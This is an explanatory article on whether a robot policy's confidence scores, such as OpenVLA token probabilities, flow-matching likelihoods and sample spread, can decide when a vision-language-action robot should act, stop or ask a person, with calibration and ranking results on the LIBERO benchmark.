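# Policy confidence as a test of whether a robot should act

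## Gating a robot's actions on confidence

Under confidence gating, a robot carries out its next action only if a score for that action is high enough. Otherwise it does something more cautious, such as stopping or asking a person. Interest in gating has grown because many robots now run on large neural networks that produce a candidate score as a by-product of choosing a movement. Researchers disagree about how useful that score is for gating.

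The networks discussed here are embodied foundation models, which learn from large, varied datasets and then control a physical body. Most are vision-language-action models (VLAs). A VLA starts as a vision-language model, a network trained on web images and text to answer questions about pictures. Developers then train it to output movements, using recordings of robots that are often steered remotely by a person. The result is a policy, a learned mapping from the robot's observations and instruction to its next action.

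Google's RT-2, announced in July 2023, was the first VLA. *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026) explains how it worked. The model received a camera image and a question, such as what action the robot should take to move a Coke can to a photograph of Taylor Swift. It returned a string of eight numbers, seven of which set the gripper's position, its angle and how far it should open. The arm moved a few inches, the camera took a new picture, and the model received the same question again. One task could take dozens of rounds. Engineers call this a closed loop because each action changes the scene in the next image. A small early error can therefore leave the robot in a situation that its training recordings never contained. An episode is one attempt at a task, from the start until success, failure or timeout.

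These models are now used outside the laboratory. In October 2026 Physical Intelligence opened its models to outside developers, who can adapt them to their own machines and run them over the internet (*Frontier Models for Every Robot*, 2026). One partner operates a wheel loader in Utah that loads a dump truck with no operator in the loader's cab. A wrong movement by such a machine can injure someone, so a warning signal that is easy to compute would be valuable.

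### Action tokens and flow matching

VLAs differ in how they produce a movement, and this determines what kind of score a gate can draw on.

Some policies express movements in action tokens, discrete symbols that each stand for part of a movement. The usual example is OpenVLA, an openly released model with 7 billion parameters that takes a camera image and an instruction and outputs an action with seven components, covering the gripper's change of position, its rotation and its opening. *OpenVLA* (2024) explains that the developers took the range of each component in the training data, trimmed the extreme 1% at either end, and divided the rest into 256 equal bins. Each bin became a token, replacing one of the 256 least-used entries in the language model's vocabulary. The developers then trained the model on 970,000 robot episodes to predict the next token, as is standard for language models.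 At every step, the network assigns a probability to each bin for each of the seven components in turn, and anyone who runs the model can read these probabilities. The robot normally executes the most probable bin for each component.

Diffusion and flow-matching policies offer no such list of options. Black, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *π0*, describe a policy that takes two or three camera images, a command and the robot's joint angles, and begins with random noise in place of an action. It then refines the noise in ten small steps:

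A(τ + 0.1) = A(τ) + 0.1 · v(A(τ), o)

Here A(τ) is the partly formed action, o is the observation, and v is the direction of change that the network has learned to predict. τ runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (a finished movement). The output is a chunk of 50 consecutive actions, or one second of motion at the model's highest control rate of 50 commands per second. Robots often execute only the first part of a chunk before the policy computes a new one, but a gate on such a policy still allows or blocks a stretch of movement rather than a single command.

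It is difficult to get the probability of an action from a flow-matching policy. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) note in *π0.7* that the action-generating part of their model, a later one in the π0 series, optimises only an approximate lower bound on an action's likelihood. Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks*, omitted probability-based scores for π0 because its action probabilities have no direct interpretation. π0.7 does train on action tokens, but these teach only its vision-language backbone, while a separate flow-matching component generates the motion. A probability taken from the backbone would therefore describe a prediction that the robot does not execute. Other scores are possible, such as how much several actions differ when generated from different noise.

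This matters because the field has been moving away from readable tokens. In *Vision-Language-Action Models*, a survey of 89 works, Kadam and Parsa (2026) call flow matching the current default in frontier systems. *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) introduced a successor to OpenVLA that replaces the token output with a small network that computes continuous values directly. According to Kadam and Parsa, the new recipe raised OpenVLA's average success on a standard benchmark from 76.5% to 97.1%. It also removed the token probabilities. Findings about token confidence therefore need further evidence before they can be applied to many of the strongest current policies.

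### The LIBERO benchmark

That comparison uses the LIBERO benchmark, as do most studies of VLA confidence. *LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) provides 130 simulated manipulation tasks, each with a written instruction and 50 human demonstrations. Three suites of ten tasks vary the spatial layout (Spatial), the objects (Object) and the goal (Goal). A further hundred tasks mix these demands, and researchers usually test ten long tasks from this group as a separate suite, called LIBERO-Long or LIBERO-10. The simulator decides success by checking logical conditions, such as whether the bowl is on the plate, so every episode has an unambiguous label.

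Confidence research needs many such labels. In *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Zollo and Zemel (2025) ran each of the ten tasks in a suite from 50 starting arrangements, for a total of 500 episodes per suite. They estimate that an equivalent study on physical robots would take thousands of executions.

*How Much of Your VLA Is kNN* (2026) reports success rates of around 97% or higher on LIBERO for several modern VLAs. At that rate, 500 episodes contain about 15 failures, too few to measure precisely how well a confidence score predicts them. The original OpenVLA fails far more often. Godwin (2026), in *CalVLA*, recorded 257 failures in 500 episodes on the long tasks. In *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), models with success rates above 90% nearly collapsed when the experimenters moved objects or slightly altered the task. On the Goal suite with moved objects, OpenVLA and π0 succeeded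 in no episodes and the later π0.5 in 38%. The failure rate at a threshold that looks safe on standard LIBERO could therefore be very different after a modest change to the scene.

### Which action, and whether to act

A policy is used to choose the best action, but that choice does not necessarily show whether the robot should act at all, which is what a gate has to determine.

Godwin points out that a high token probability in OpenVLA shows that the distribution is concentrated, but not how likely the robot is to complete the task. For example, a policy that has learned from ordinary drawers may place nearly all its probability on pulling the handle of a jammed drawer. Pulling is still the most sensible movement, but the attempt will fail. Conversely, if a cup has equally good grips on the left and the right, the policy may divide its probability between them, so that neither exceeds one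 half even though both would work.

Raw confidence is a score taken directly from the policy's action distribution, or from repeated samples, without any training on task outcomes. Ideally, the gate would instead use success confidence, an estimate of the probability that the current episode will end in success. *VLAConf* (2026) writes this as p(Y = 1 | ρₜ, l), where Y is 1 for a successful episode and 0 for a failed one, ρₜ is everything observed up to time t, and l is the instruction. The estimate can be made before the robot moves or updated during the episode. Much of the research on gating concerns how well raw confidence can substitute for success confidence.

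Whatever the source of the score, the gate has three parts:

- The score is a number that should be higher when success is more likely. Some designs use an uncertainty score instead, which runs the other way.
- The threshold is the value that the score must reach before the robot acts. Raising it lowers coverage, the share of cases in which the robot acts. If the score is informative, it also lowers selective risk, the failure rate among those cases.
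- The fallback is what happens when the gate withholds an action. The robot might stop, return to a starting position, ask a person, or switch to another controller.

Most research effort goes into the score, but Gaus, Charaja and Haeufle (2026), in *Confidence-Gated Robot Autonomy*, give some reason to think that the threshold and the fallback deserve more attention. They compared seven uncertainty scores on models that recognise human activities from sensor recordings. When the thresholds let through the same share of cases, all seven scores led to nearly the same decisions to act or defer. The threshold had a much larger effect. On one dataset, the model erred in 36.5% of all cases but in only 19.9% of the tenth where it was most confident, whereas swapping one simple score for another changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. In a simple navigation simulation, both costs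 and collisions rose substantially when the fallback was to drive straight on instead of waiting safely.

These results came from classifiers and a stylised simulation, not VLAs, and the near-equality of the scores may not hold for policies that act over hundreds of steps. The scores were also nearly equal only when the model was reasonably accurate. Below an accuracy level that differed between datasets, they ranked errors weakly and erratically. The finding about fallbacks seems safer to generalise. Stopping is still an action, for example when a robot is carrying a full pan, so the gate's usefulness depends on how good the fallback is.

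*Act, Think or Abstain* (2026) replaces the fixed threshold with a learned classifier that sorts tasks into familiar, partly familiar and unfamiliar. The robot acts at once on familiar tasks and abstains on unfamiliar ones. If a task is partly familiar, the system revises the prompt and classifies the task again, and the robot acts only if the task is now classified as familiar.

### Calibration and ranking

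Researchers judge confidence scores by two standards, calibration and ranking. Scores are well calibrated if they match observed success rates, so a robot should succeed in 80% of the episodes in which it reports 80% confidence. Ranking, also called discrimination, depends only on the order of the scores, and is good if episodes that fail receive lower scores than episodes that succeed.

The common measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). The analyst sorts N episodes into groups with similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and success rate in each group, and averages the gaps in proportion to group size:

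ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / N) · |average confidenceₖ − success rateₖ|

Here nₖ is the number of episodes in group k. The result depends somewhat on the grouping. Zollo and Zemel use 12 groups of equal size in most of their experiments. The Brier score, which needs no groups, is the mean of (c − y)², where c is the stated probability and y is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Lower values are better.

Ranking is usually measured by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a score ranks a randomly drawn failure as riskier than a randomly drawn success, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 means that every failure ranks as riskier than every success.

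The two standards can diverge widely. Suppose a robot attempts 100 episodes and succeeds in 80. Score A is 0.80 for every episode. Score B is 0.99 for each episode that will succeed and 0.90 for each that will fail.

| | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|
| Value for the 80 successes | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| Value for the 20 failures | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| ECE | 0 | about 0.19 |
| Brier score | 0.160 | about 0.162 |
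| AUROC | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Coverage with a threshold of 0.95 | 0% | 80% |
| Selective risk with a threshold of 0.95 | undefined (no actions) | 0% |

Score A is perfectly calibrated but useless as a gate, because a threshold of 0.80 or lower lets through every episode, including all 20 failures, and any higher threshold stops the robot from ever acting. Score B is badly miscalibrated, since it assigns 90% confidence to episodes that always fail, but a threshold of 0.95 separates the successes from the failures without error.

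The Brier score barely distinguishes A from B, although their errors are of different kinds. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues split the Brier score into two terms, one for miscalibration and one for the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once the confidence score is known. A has no miscalibration, so its Brier score consists entirely of remaining uncertainty, 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.160. B's confidence score reveals the outcome completely, so its whole Brier score of 0.162 is miscalibration. An engineer could repair B entirely by relabelling a confidence of 0.99 as 1 and 0.90 as 0, but no relabelling of A can separate its episodes because they all have the same confidence score.

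Calibration still matters. An operator can get the right overall success rate from score A, which helps in deciding whether to deploy the robot. Someone who took B's 0.90 at face value would approve an action that was bound to fail. B works as a gate only because someone knows where to set the threshold, and outside a constructed example they have to learn that from past episodes that resemble the new ones.

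### Two positions on policy confidence

Zollo and Zemel hold that token confidence can carry usable information about success. They reason that a policy tends to assign high probability to its selected action in familiar situations, where it also tends to succeed. They treat this as a hypothesis to test, and report informative but uneven signals from token-based policies in simulation.

*Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026), a literature review by the chief executive of the company STATE16, argues that "model likelihood is not a safety certificate". It treats permission to act as a separate decision, which also depends on whether the robot's picture of its surroundings is reliable, the movement is physically safe and the site's rules allow it. The possible outcomes include acting, stopping, modifying the action and escalating to a person.

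The two claims are compatible, and Zollo and Zemel themselves warn that a well-calibrated policy may still violate physical safety constraints. The practical dispute is over how much a gate should rely on the confidence score alone. Part of the difficulty is how success is defined. LIBERO's simulator checks whether the goal conditions hold, so a robot that knocks over a glass while placing the bowl can still pass. Even if the score predicted this success label perfectly, a gate that relied on it would allow that episode.

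## What a policy's confidence measures

A policy learns from demonstrations to predict what the demonstrator would do next. Its raw confidence summarises how concentrated that prediction is. Reducing the network's output to one number takes several steps, most of which discard information that a gate could use to decide whether the robot should act.

### From logits to one number

At each step OpenVLA's network computes 256 numbers, called logits, for each of the seven action components. Each logit belongs to one bin, and a larger logit means that the network favours that bin more. The softmax function converts them into probabilities:

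pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zₖ is the logit of bin k. The results are all positive and sum to one. Zollo and Zemel take the probability of the chosen bin as the confidence for that component, which gives seven numbers. They usually average these numbers, but they also tried other rules for combining them.

Suppose a policy gives its chosen bin a probability of 0.95 in each of the six movement components, but only 0.20 in the gripper component.

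| Rule | Confidence |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.84 |
| Geometric mean | 0.76 |
| Product | 0.15 |
| Minimum | 0.20 |
| Maximum | 0.95 |

A gate that required a mean token probability of at least 0.80 would let this action through, even though the policy is uncertain about the gripper command. That command is the only component that matters if the robot is about to close its fingers on a wine glass. A gate based on the minimum would stop the action, but it would also stop the robot over an uncertain gripper command while the arm crosses empty space. The product of the token probabilities is the probability that the policy assigns to the whole seven-token action. It shrinks as the number of tokens grows, and the geometric mean corrects for this.

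No rule was best for all four token-based models in Zollo and Zemel's comparison. Taking the minimum gave the lowest calibration error for MolmoAct and the highest for NORA and UniVLA.

Entropy draws on all the bins instead of only the chosen one:

H = −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ

Entropy is zero when one bin has all the probability, and about 5.5 (using natural logarithms) when all 256 bins are equally likely. If two bins have a probability of 0.5 each, the entropy is 0.69. If one bin has 0.5 and the other 255 share the rest equally, the entropy is 3.46, although the top probability is the same. Entropy ignores where the bins lie, so an even split between two neighbouring bins, which stand for almost the same movement, has the same entropy as an even split between hard left and hard right. *Evaluating Uncertainty and Quality of Vision-Language-Action-enabled Robots* (2025) adapted both top probability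 and entropy to VLAs from their use with language models.

A score for a whole episode also has to combine the time steps. The usual method is to average the entropy over all steps and components. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting Uncertainty to Critical Moments*, call the result the "Averaging Trap". Suppose that entropy is 0.5 for 290 steps and jumps to 3.0 for the ten steps in which the robot fumbles its grasp. The episode's mean is 0.58, which is lower than that of an uneventful episode with a steady 0.6. Tang and colleagues instead average over short windows and keep the highest window:

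S = maxₜ (1/w) · (eₜ + eₜ₊₁ + … + eₜ₊w₋₁)

Here eₜ is the mean entropy of the seven components at step t, and w is the window length. With w = 10, the fumbled episode scores 3.0 and the uneventful one 0.6. Taking the highest single value did worse than the plain average in the paper's tests, because successful episodes also contain brief, harmless spikes.

Not every token stands for one component of a movement. UniVLA chooses four tokens from a list of 16 and decodes them jointly into all the components. π0-FAST, a token-based relative of π0, encodes a whole chunk of actions using the discrete cosine transform, which describes a curve as a sum of waves. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues point out that π0-FAST's token probabilities do not correspond to individual action components. *INSIGHT* (2025), which uses the same model to decide when a robot should ask for help, therefore works with the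 uncertainty of the whole token sequence. Token probabilities also differ in scale between policies. If all options were equally likely, each UniVLA token would have a probability of 1/16, or about 0.06, and each OpenVLA bin about 0.004.

### Why it is not a probability of success

The probabilities over the available actions sum to one, so the policy always assigns all of its confidence to movements. If the camera fails and the image goes black, the network still outputs seven complete distributions. Softmax also removes some evidence that no action fits well, because its output depends only on the differences between logits. With two options, logits of 10 and 8 give probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12, and so do logits of 2 and 0.

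A policy's options include "do not attempt this task" only if the demonstrations included refusals. For example, demonstrators could have withdrawn the arm and waited whenever the requested object was missing. A bin for zero movement does not specifically indicate refusal, because a demonstrator may also hold still while lining up a grasp.

Action confidence can therefore be low when success is likely, as with the cup that has two equally good grips, or high when failure is likely, as with the jammed drawer. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) describes a policy that confidently places an object in the wrong location. A robot that misreads its instruction may also reach for the wrong cup with high confidence at every step.

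Zollo and Zemel point out a related problem that arises near the end of an episode. Once a bottle has fallen and the robot cannot recover it, the chance of success is zero. The policy may still assign high confidence to its next movement, such as returning the arm to its resting position.

Francis-Meretzki and colleagues make the gap precise with a two-step task in their Example 4.1. In the first state, the agent can choose action a, which earns nothing, or action a′, which earns a reward of 1. Both lead to a second state, where neither action earns anything. An episode succeeds if its total reward reaches 1.

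An optimal policy always chooses a′ in the first state. Its choice in the second state has no effect, so it can pick either action at random. Suppose a learner copies this policy perfectly from its demonstrations. The learned policy then has a confidence of 1 in the first state and 0.5 in the second, yet every episode succeeds. A gate that requests help when confidence falls below 0.8 would do so at the second step of every episode, even though either action would succeed. More data or a better network would not change this, because the learned policy is already optimal and its predictions of the demonstrator are correct.

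Confidence can also overstate the chance of success. If the policy had instead learned to always choose a in the first state, its confidence there would be 1, but it would never succeed.

Francis-Meretzki and colleagues give the gripper as a practical example. While an empty hand moves through the air, it usually makes no difference whether the fingers are open or closed. If the demonstrators opened and closed them at random, the policy will be very uncertain about a command that does not affect the task.

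The example shows that a link between action probability and success isn't guaranteed, though the two may still be related in practice. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues found that action probabilities can become competitive predictors of success, but only after a second model has been trained on labelled episodes to interpret them.

### How bin width changes the score

Token confidence also depends on how finely the developers divided the range of movement. Suppose a policy's prediction for one component is a Gaussian (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 0.02, on a scale from −1 to 1. With 256 bins, each bin is 0.0078 wide, and a bin centred on the peak of the curve contains about 0.15 of the probability. With 128 bins, each bin is twice as wide, and a bin centred on the peak contains about 0.30.

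Confidence doubles when the number of bins is halved from 256 to 128, even though the robot's physical uncertainty is the same. A threshold of 0.25 would block the policy with 256 bins and allow the one with 128. Entropy has the same problem, falling from about 2.4 to about 1.7.

Confidence also depends on where the curve sits relative to the bins, especially if the curve is narrow. With a standard deviation of 0.002 and 256 bins, a curve centred on a bin gives a top probability of 0.95. Moving the curve by half a bin, or 0.004, puts its peak on the boundary between two bins, and each receives 0.50. Confidence almost halves, although the two bins represent nearly identical movements.

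The training data affect the score in a similar way. OpenVLA's bins span the range of movements in its training data, so a dataset with larger movements has wider bins in millimetres. The same physical spread then produces a higher top probability. A threshold chosen for one robot, dataset or action component may therefore not suit another, even with the same model architecture.

### Likelihood in diffusion and flow policies

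Diffusion and flow-matching policies define a probability density over continuous movements instead of token probabilities. In the Gaussian example with a standard deviation of 0.02, the peak density is about 20, which cannot be a probability because it is greater than 1. Multiplying it by the bin width gives roughly the earlier token probability. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) point out in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that, in general, a density yields a probability only when integrated over a region. A gate based on probability would therefore need a specified region, such as all movements within a millimetre of the proposed one.

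The density itself is also hard to obtain. For a flow-matching policy, it follows from the path by which noise becomes an action:

log p(A(1) | o) = log p₀(A(0)) − ∫₀¹ div v(A(τ), o) dτ

The first term on the right is the log density of the starting noise. The divergence, div v, measures whether neighbouring paths spread apart or come together at that point. The density rises where they come together, because more of the noise ends up near the same action.

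Computing the divergence exactly takes one backward pass through the network for each number in the action, as *Mean Flow Policy Optimization* (2026) explains. A chunk of 50 actions with seven components each contains 350 numbers, so ten refinement steps require 3,500 backward passes, compared with ten forward passes to generate the chunk. Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, call the exact computation prohibitive in high dimensions.

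Testing the divergence along a random direction gives an estimate with much less computation. *Stochastic Self-Distillation for Flow-Based Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) uses a single such test. Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024), in *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, put the computation for the derivatives needed for image models at roughly twice that of an ordinary network evaluation. The amount of computation is therefore not a decisive objection, but inaccuracy may be. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *π_RL*, note that the direct calculation is inaccurate when the policy uses few refinement steps, as fast robot policies do.

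Much of the work on this problem comes from reinforcement learning, which improves a policy by trial and error and often needs action likelihoods to do so. Researchers there have found several substitutes:

- Chen and colleagues add random noise to each refinement step during training, an approach they take from *ReinFlow* (2025). Each step then has a simple Gaussian probability, and the product over all the steps gives the probability of the whole path from noise to action.
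- *CrossVLA* (2026) measures how far the network's predicted direction of change is from the direction that would lead straight to the action. It averages the squared error at four points along the path, and treats a smaller error as a higher likelihood.

These substitutes suit their purpose of comparing the same action under two versions of a policy. A gate has to compare different actions in different scenes, which is harder to do with an approximate score. The noise-based substitute also describes a policy that the robot does not run, because Chen and colleagues discard the added noise network after training.

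### High likelihood and unfamiliar inputs

Even an exact likelihood might not reveal that an input is unfamiliar. Nalisnick and colleagues trained a generative model called Glow on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and tested it on photographs of house numbers, which were not in its training data. Glow gave the house numbers a higher likelihood than new CIFAR-10 images, the opposite of what the researchers expected. The house numbers averaged 2.39 bits per dimension and the new CIFAR-10 images 3.46, where lower means more likely. Two other kinds of generative model showed the same effect. However, a model trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 images the higher likelihood.

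In a follow-up, *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) proposed that the region of highest density may contain almost none of the data. For example, in a 350-dimensional Gaussian where each coordinate has a standard deviation of 1, the density is highest at the point where every coordinate is zero. Yet nearly all samples lie about 18.7 units from that point, because hundreds of small deviations add up, so a sample at the centre would be extremely unusual despite its high density.

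Researchers still dispute this explanation. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) found that simpler images tend to receive higher likelihoods. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) describes other accounts that attribute the effect to errors in the learned density, or to low-level visual features that very different datasets share. Researchers have proposed many corrections, and *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) lists five types, including likelihood ratios and adjustments for complexity.

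Diffusion models show a related effect. Karczewski and colleagues searched for the images with the highest likelihood under these models and found cartoon-like drawings and blurry pictures, although the training data contained no cartoons. On one set of face photographs, simpler images had higher likelihood, and the correlation between likelihood and the amount of information in the image was 97%.

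These experiments used images, and the effect may be weaker or different for robot movements. A more basic problem for a gate is that the image models estimated how common an image is, whereas a policy estimates how likely an action is given an image, p(a | o). Even a perfect estimate of p(a | o) does not include p(o), the probability of encountering that scene. So a policy could assign a very high density to one movement in a scene unlike anything in its training data.

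### Disagreement between samples

Since likelihoods are awkward, most raw scores for diffusion and flow policies rely on sampling. The robot's computer holds the observation fixed, generates several actions from different random noise, and measures how much they differ. *SAFE* (2025), a study of failure detection in VLAs, includes two such scores among its baselines. One is the total variation of the K sampled actions. A common way to calculate such a spread is:

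spread = (1/K) · Σₖ ‖Aₖ − Ā‖²

Here Aₖ is one sampled action and Ā is the average of all samples. The other score is the entropy of the cluster labels, where each cluster contains similar actions.

Suppose five of ten samples pass an obstacle on the left and five on the right. The spread is large and grows with the distance between the routes, but the cluster entropy stays at 0.69. If all ten samples went in different directions, the entropy would rise to 2.30. Clustering can therefore distinguish a choice between two clear plans from general confusion, although the result depends on how similar two actions must be to share a cluster.

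*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) argues that variance alone is not very informative, because a policy can generate very different actions in successful episodes. Its score estimates the entropy of the sampled actions separately for each future time step in the chunk, then combines these estimates over a sliding window.

Agia and colleagues compare predictions over time instead. If a policy predicts 16 actions and the robot executes eight before predicting again, the last eight actions of the old chunk cover the same moments as the first eight of the new one. Their method samples a batch of chunks at each prediction, measures the statistical distance between the two sets of overlapping actions, and adds up the distances over the episode. The total stays small if the policy keeps sampling both routes in the same proportions, and grows large if it switches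 back and forth between left and right. The method cannot detect a robot that consistently carries out a wrong plan, so Agia and colleagues pair it with a separate model that analyzes video of the task.

Drawing several samples multiplies the computation, though they can run in parallel. *The Geometry of Flow-Matching Uncertainty* (Rao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a score that needs only one sample. It shows that if a flow-matching policy were completely certain, every path from noise to action would be a straight line travelled at constant speed, so bends in the path indicate uncertainty. The score adds up the changes in velocity between refinement steps and divides by the average speed.

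For the flow-matching policy π0.5 on LIBERO, the rank correlation between this score and the spread of repeated samples was 0.54 over the full path. It rose to 0.79 when Rao and colleagues used only the first five of ten steps, which worked best. On RoboCasa, a set of simulated kitchen tasks, the figures were 0.38 and 0.68. The score is a fair but imperfect substitute for sampling, and it is also limited by what sampling measures.

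### Varied demonstrations and missing knowledge

Samples can disagree for two reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from variation in the data, because several actions fit the same observation and demonstrators choose different ones. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, when the training data do not settle what to do. More demonstrations of the right kind can reduce epistemic uncertainty, but aleatoric uncertainty remains if, for example, two routes are both good.

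Rao and colleagues illustrate both kinds of uncertainty with π0.5. Aleatoric uncertainty appeared mostly near physical contact, for example when the policy had to choose whether and when to close the gripper on a mug, and the samples formed distinct groups. Epistemic uncertainty often appeared after unexpected collisions or jitter, and the samples scattered widely. The paths bent in both cases, so a high score alone does not identify the cause.

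In theory, one can separate the two by asking what other policies would have predicted if they fitted the training data equally well. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) gives the standard formula:

total variance = average variance within each policy + variance between the policies' mean actions

The variance within policies is the aleatoric part, and the variance between them is the epistemic part. Römer and colleagues use an entropy-based version called mutual information, which is the entropy of the policies' combined prediction minus the average entropy of their separate predictions. The table shows both versions for two policies that choose between left (−1), straight ahead (0) and right (+1).

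| Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Variance within | Variance between | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left or right, evenly | Left or right, evenly | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Always left | Always right | 0 | 1 | 0.69 |
| Left or right, evenly | Always straight ahead | 0.5 | 0 | 0.69 |

When one policy always goes left and the other always goes right, each has a raw confidence of 1 and produces identical samples every time. Someone who had only one of them would see no sign that equally good training could have led to the opposite action. This is the most serious limitation of raw confidence from a single policy, because it can miss the cases in which the robot lacks the relevant experience. The variance formula also fails when one policy splits evenly between left and right and the other goes straight ahead, because their mean actions are the same even though the policies disagree completely. Mutual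 information detects this disagreement.

Römer and colleagues apply this idea to flow-matching policies by training a small ensemble of models that learn the same task separately. At each refinement step, they compare the directions in which the models would change the same partly formed action. They average the squared differences, giving more weight to later steps. This avoids computing likelihoods, but developers have to train several models and the robot has to run them.

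Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty are difficult to separate cleanly in practice. *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) warns that many scores labelled epistemic still respond to aleatoric noise. A common test checks whether errors fall when a system rejects its most uncertain cases, but it can't distinguish the two kinds of uncertainty because rejecting ambiguous cases also reduces errors. *Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning for Image-Based Continuous Control with Gaussian and Beta Policies* (2026) adds that the problem grows as policies get better at representing several valid actions, because more of their disagreement is then between valid actions.

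The distinction matters for a gate because the two kinds of uncertainty can call for different responses. If both routes round an obstacle are safe, the robot should pick one and keep to it. If the scene is unfamiliar, stopping or asking a person is more sensible. But aleatoric uncertainty can also be a reason to ask. When someone asks for "the cup" and there are two on the table, more robot data won't resolve the ambiguity, so the robot should ask which one they mean.

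Low epistemic uncertainty also does not guarantee success. The members of an ensemble usually learn from the same demonstrations. If every demonstration of "pick up the cup" used the red cup, all the members may reach for the red one when a person wants the blue one, and because they agree, the measured uncertainty will be low even though they are wrong.

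## How well raw confidence predicts success

Zollo and Zemel tested whether raw confidence tracks success in practice by comparing token confidence with the outcomes of 11,000 simulated episodes.

### Confidence before the robot moves

The study tested four openly released token-based VLAs: OpenVLA, MolmoAct, UniVLA and NORA. Their developers had fine-tuned (further trained) all four on the LIBERO suites used for the test. The study ran each model on four suites, making 16 model-suite pairs. It also ran two compressed versions of OpenVLA, with weights stored in 8 or 4 bits, on the Spatial, Object and Goal suites, adding six pairs. Each of the 22 pairs has 500 episodes.

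Zollo and Zemel mostly measured confidence at the first time step, because a warning is most useful before the robot has touched anything. The table shows each uncompressed model's success rate and the ECE of its first-step confidence.

| Model | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 82.8%, ECE 0.088 | 88.0%, ECE 0.060 | 75.8%, ECE 0.151 | 53.2%, ECE 0.381 |
| MolmoAct | 86.0%, ECE 0.113 | 93.6%, ECE 0.046 | 84.6%, ECE 0.129 | 77.2%, ECE 0.175 |
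| UniVLA | 97.2%, ECE 0.162 | 96.2%, ECE 0.082 | 95.8%, ECE 0.116 | 93.2%, ECE 0.134 |
| NORA | 89.4%, ECE 0.099 | 96.0%, ECE 0.210 | 88.0%, ECE 0.065 | 67.4%, ECE 0.184 |

For OpenVLA and MolmoAct, expected calibration error (ECE) rises steadily with the failure rate. UniVLA and NORA, however, have their highest ECE on the suite where they fail least. A high success rate is therefore no evidence that a policy's confidence is well calibrated. Zollo and Zemel suggest that training may explain the difference between the models, though they did not test this. OpenVLA and MolmoAct learn to predict tokens that directly represent components of the movement, whereas UniVLA and NORA learn to predict compressed codes, whose probabilities may be less closely related to success. Compressing OpenVLA's weights changed its ECE by only about 0.03 at most.

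Part of the pattern could arise even if confidence did not vary with the task. A policy with a confidence of 0.90 in every episode would have an ECE of 0.02 on a suite where it succeeds 88% of the time and 0.37 on one where it succeeds 53% of the time. To check for this, Zollo and Zemel replaced each episode's confidence with the average for its model and suite. They concluded that the match between average confidence and average success explains some but not all of the relationship.

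In all 22 pairs, always forecasting the suite's overall success rate would have given a lower (better) Brier score than using the policy's own confidence. On the long tasks, OpenVLA's confidence has a Brier score of 0.398, while a constant forecast of 0.532 would score 0.249. In the closest cases the difference is about 0.002. The comparison favors the constant forecast a little, because it requires knowing the success rate in advance.

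Splitting the Brier score into its two parts, miscalibration and the uncertainty that remains once the confidence is known, removes this unfairness. Zollo and Zemel also report a root-mean-square version of ECE, and its square is approximately the miscalibration part. For OpenVLA on the long tasks, this is 0.390², or 0.152. Subtracting it from the Brier score leaves 0.246 of remaining uncertainty. Without any confidence score, the uncertainty would be 0.249, so the score reduces it by only about 1%. The reduction is at most about 4% in the other pairs, and sorting 500 episodes into 12 groups at random would appear to give about 2%. Token confidence before the robot moved therefore contained almost no information about which episodes in a suite would succeed.

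Zollo and Zemel nevertheless describe the confidence signal as informative, partly because expected calibration error (ECE) was low in several settings. Low ECE means that average confidence was sometimes close to the success rate, but this gives a gate little basis for deciding in which episodes the robot should act.

The average over components also hides differences between them. Zollo and Zemel calculated ECE separately for each of the seven components in MolmoAct and the three versions of OpenVLA, on the Spatial and Goal suites. ECE differed by up to a factor of two within a model, and no component was consistently the best or worst. Always ignoring wrist rotation, for example, would not fix the problem, because a different component may be the least reliable in another model or suite.

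### How confidence changes during an episode

A robot can often gather more information at little risk, for example by moving its gripper closer to a glass before deciding whether to grasp it. Zollo and Zemel therefore measured calibration at 100 points throughout each episode, using OpenVLA and its 8-bit version on three suites.

In all six cases, calibration improved sharply until about halfway through the episode. It then levelled off or worsened, sometimes returning almost to its starting level. The gap in average confidence between successful and failed episodes followed a similar pattern and was usually widest near the middle. UniVLA also showed an improvement followed by a decline.

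Calibration error rises late in the episode because token confidence can stay high after success has become impossible, as with the fallen bottle. By the end, failed and successful attempts have similar confidence again.

This suggests that a gate should rely on confidence most in the middle of a task, but the robot does not know when it has reached the middle. Zollo and Zemel located each point afterward, using the episode's final length. In LIBERO, a successful episode ends when the task is complete, while a failed one usually continues until the time limit. The midpoint of a failed episode therefore tends to come later, and the robot may already have dropped the object by then, so some of the gap at the midpoint could reflect earlier failures. Zollo and Zemel suggest that a deployed system could estimate its progress from elapsed time or camera images, but they leave this to future work.

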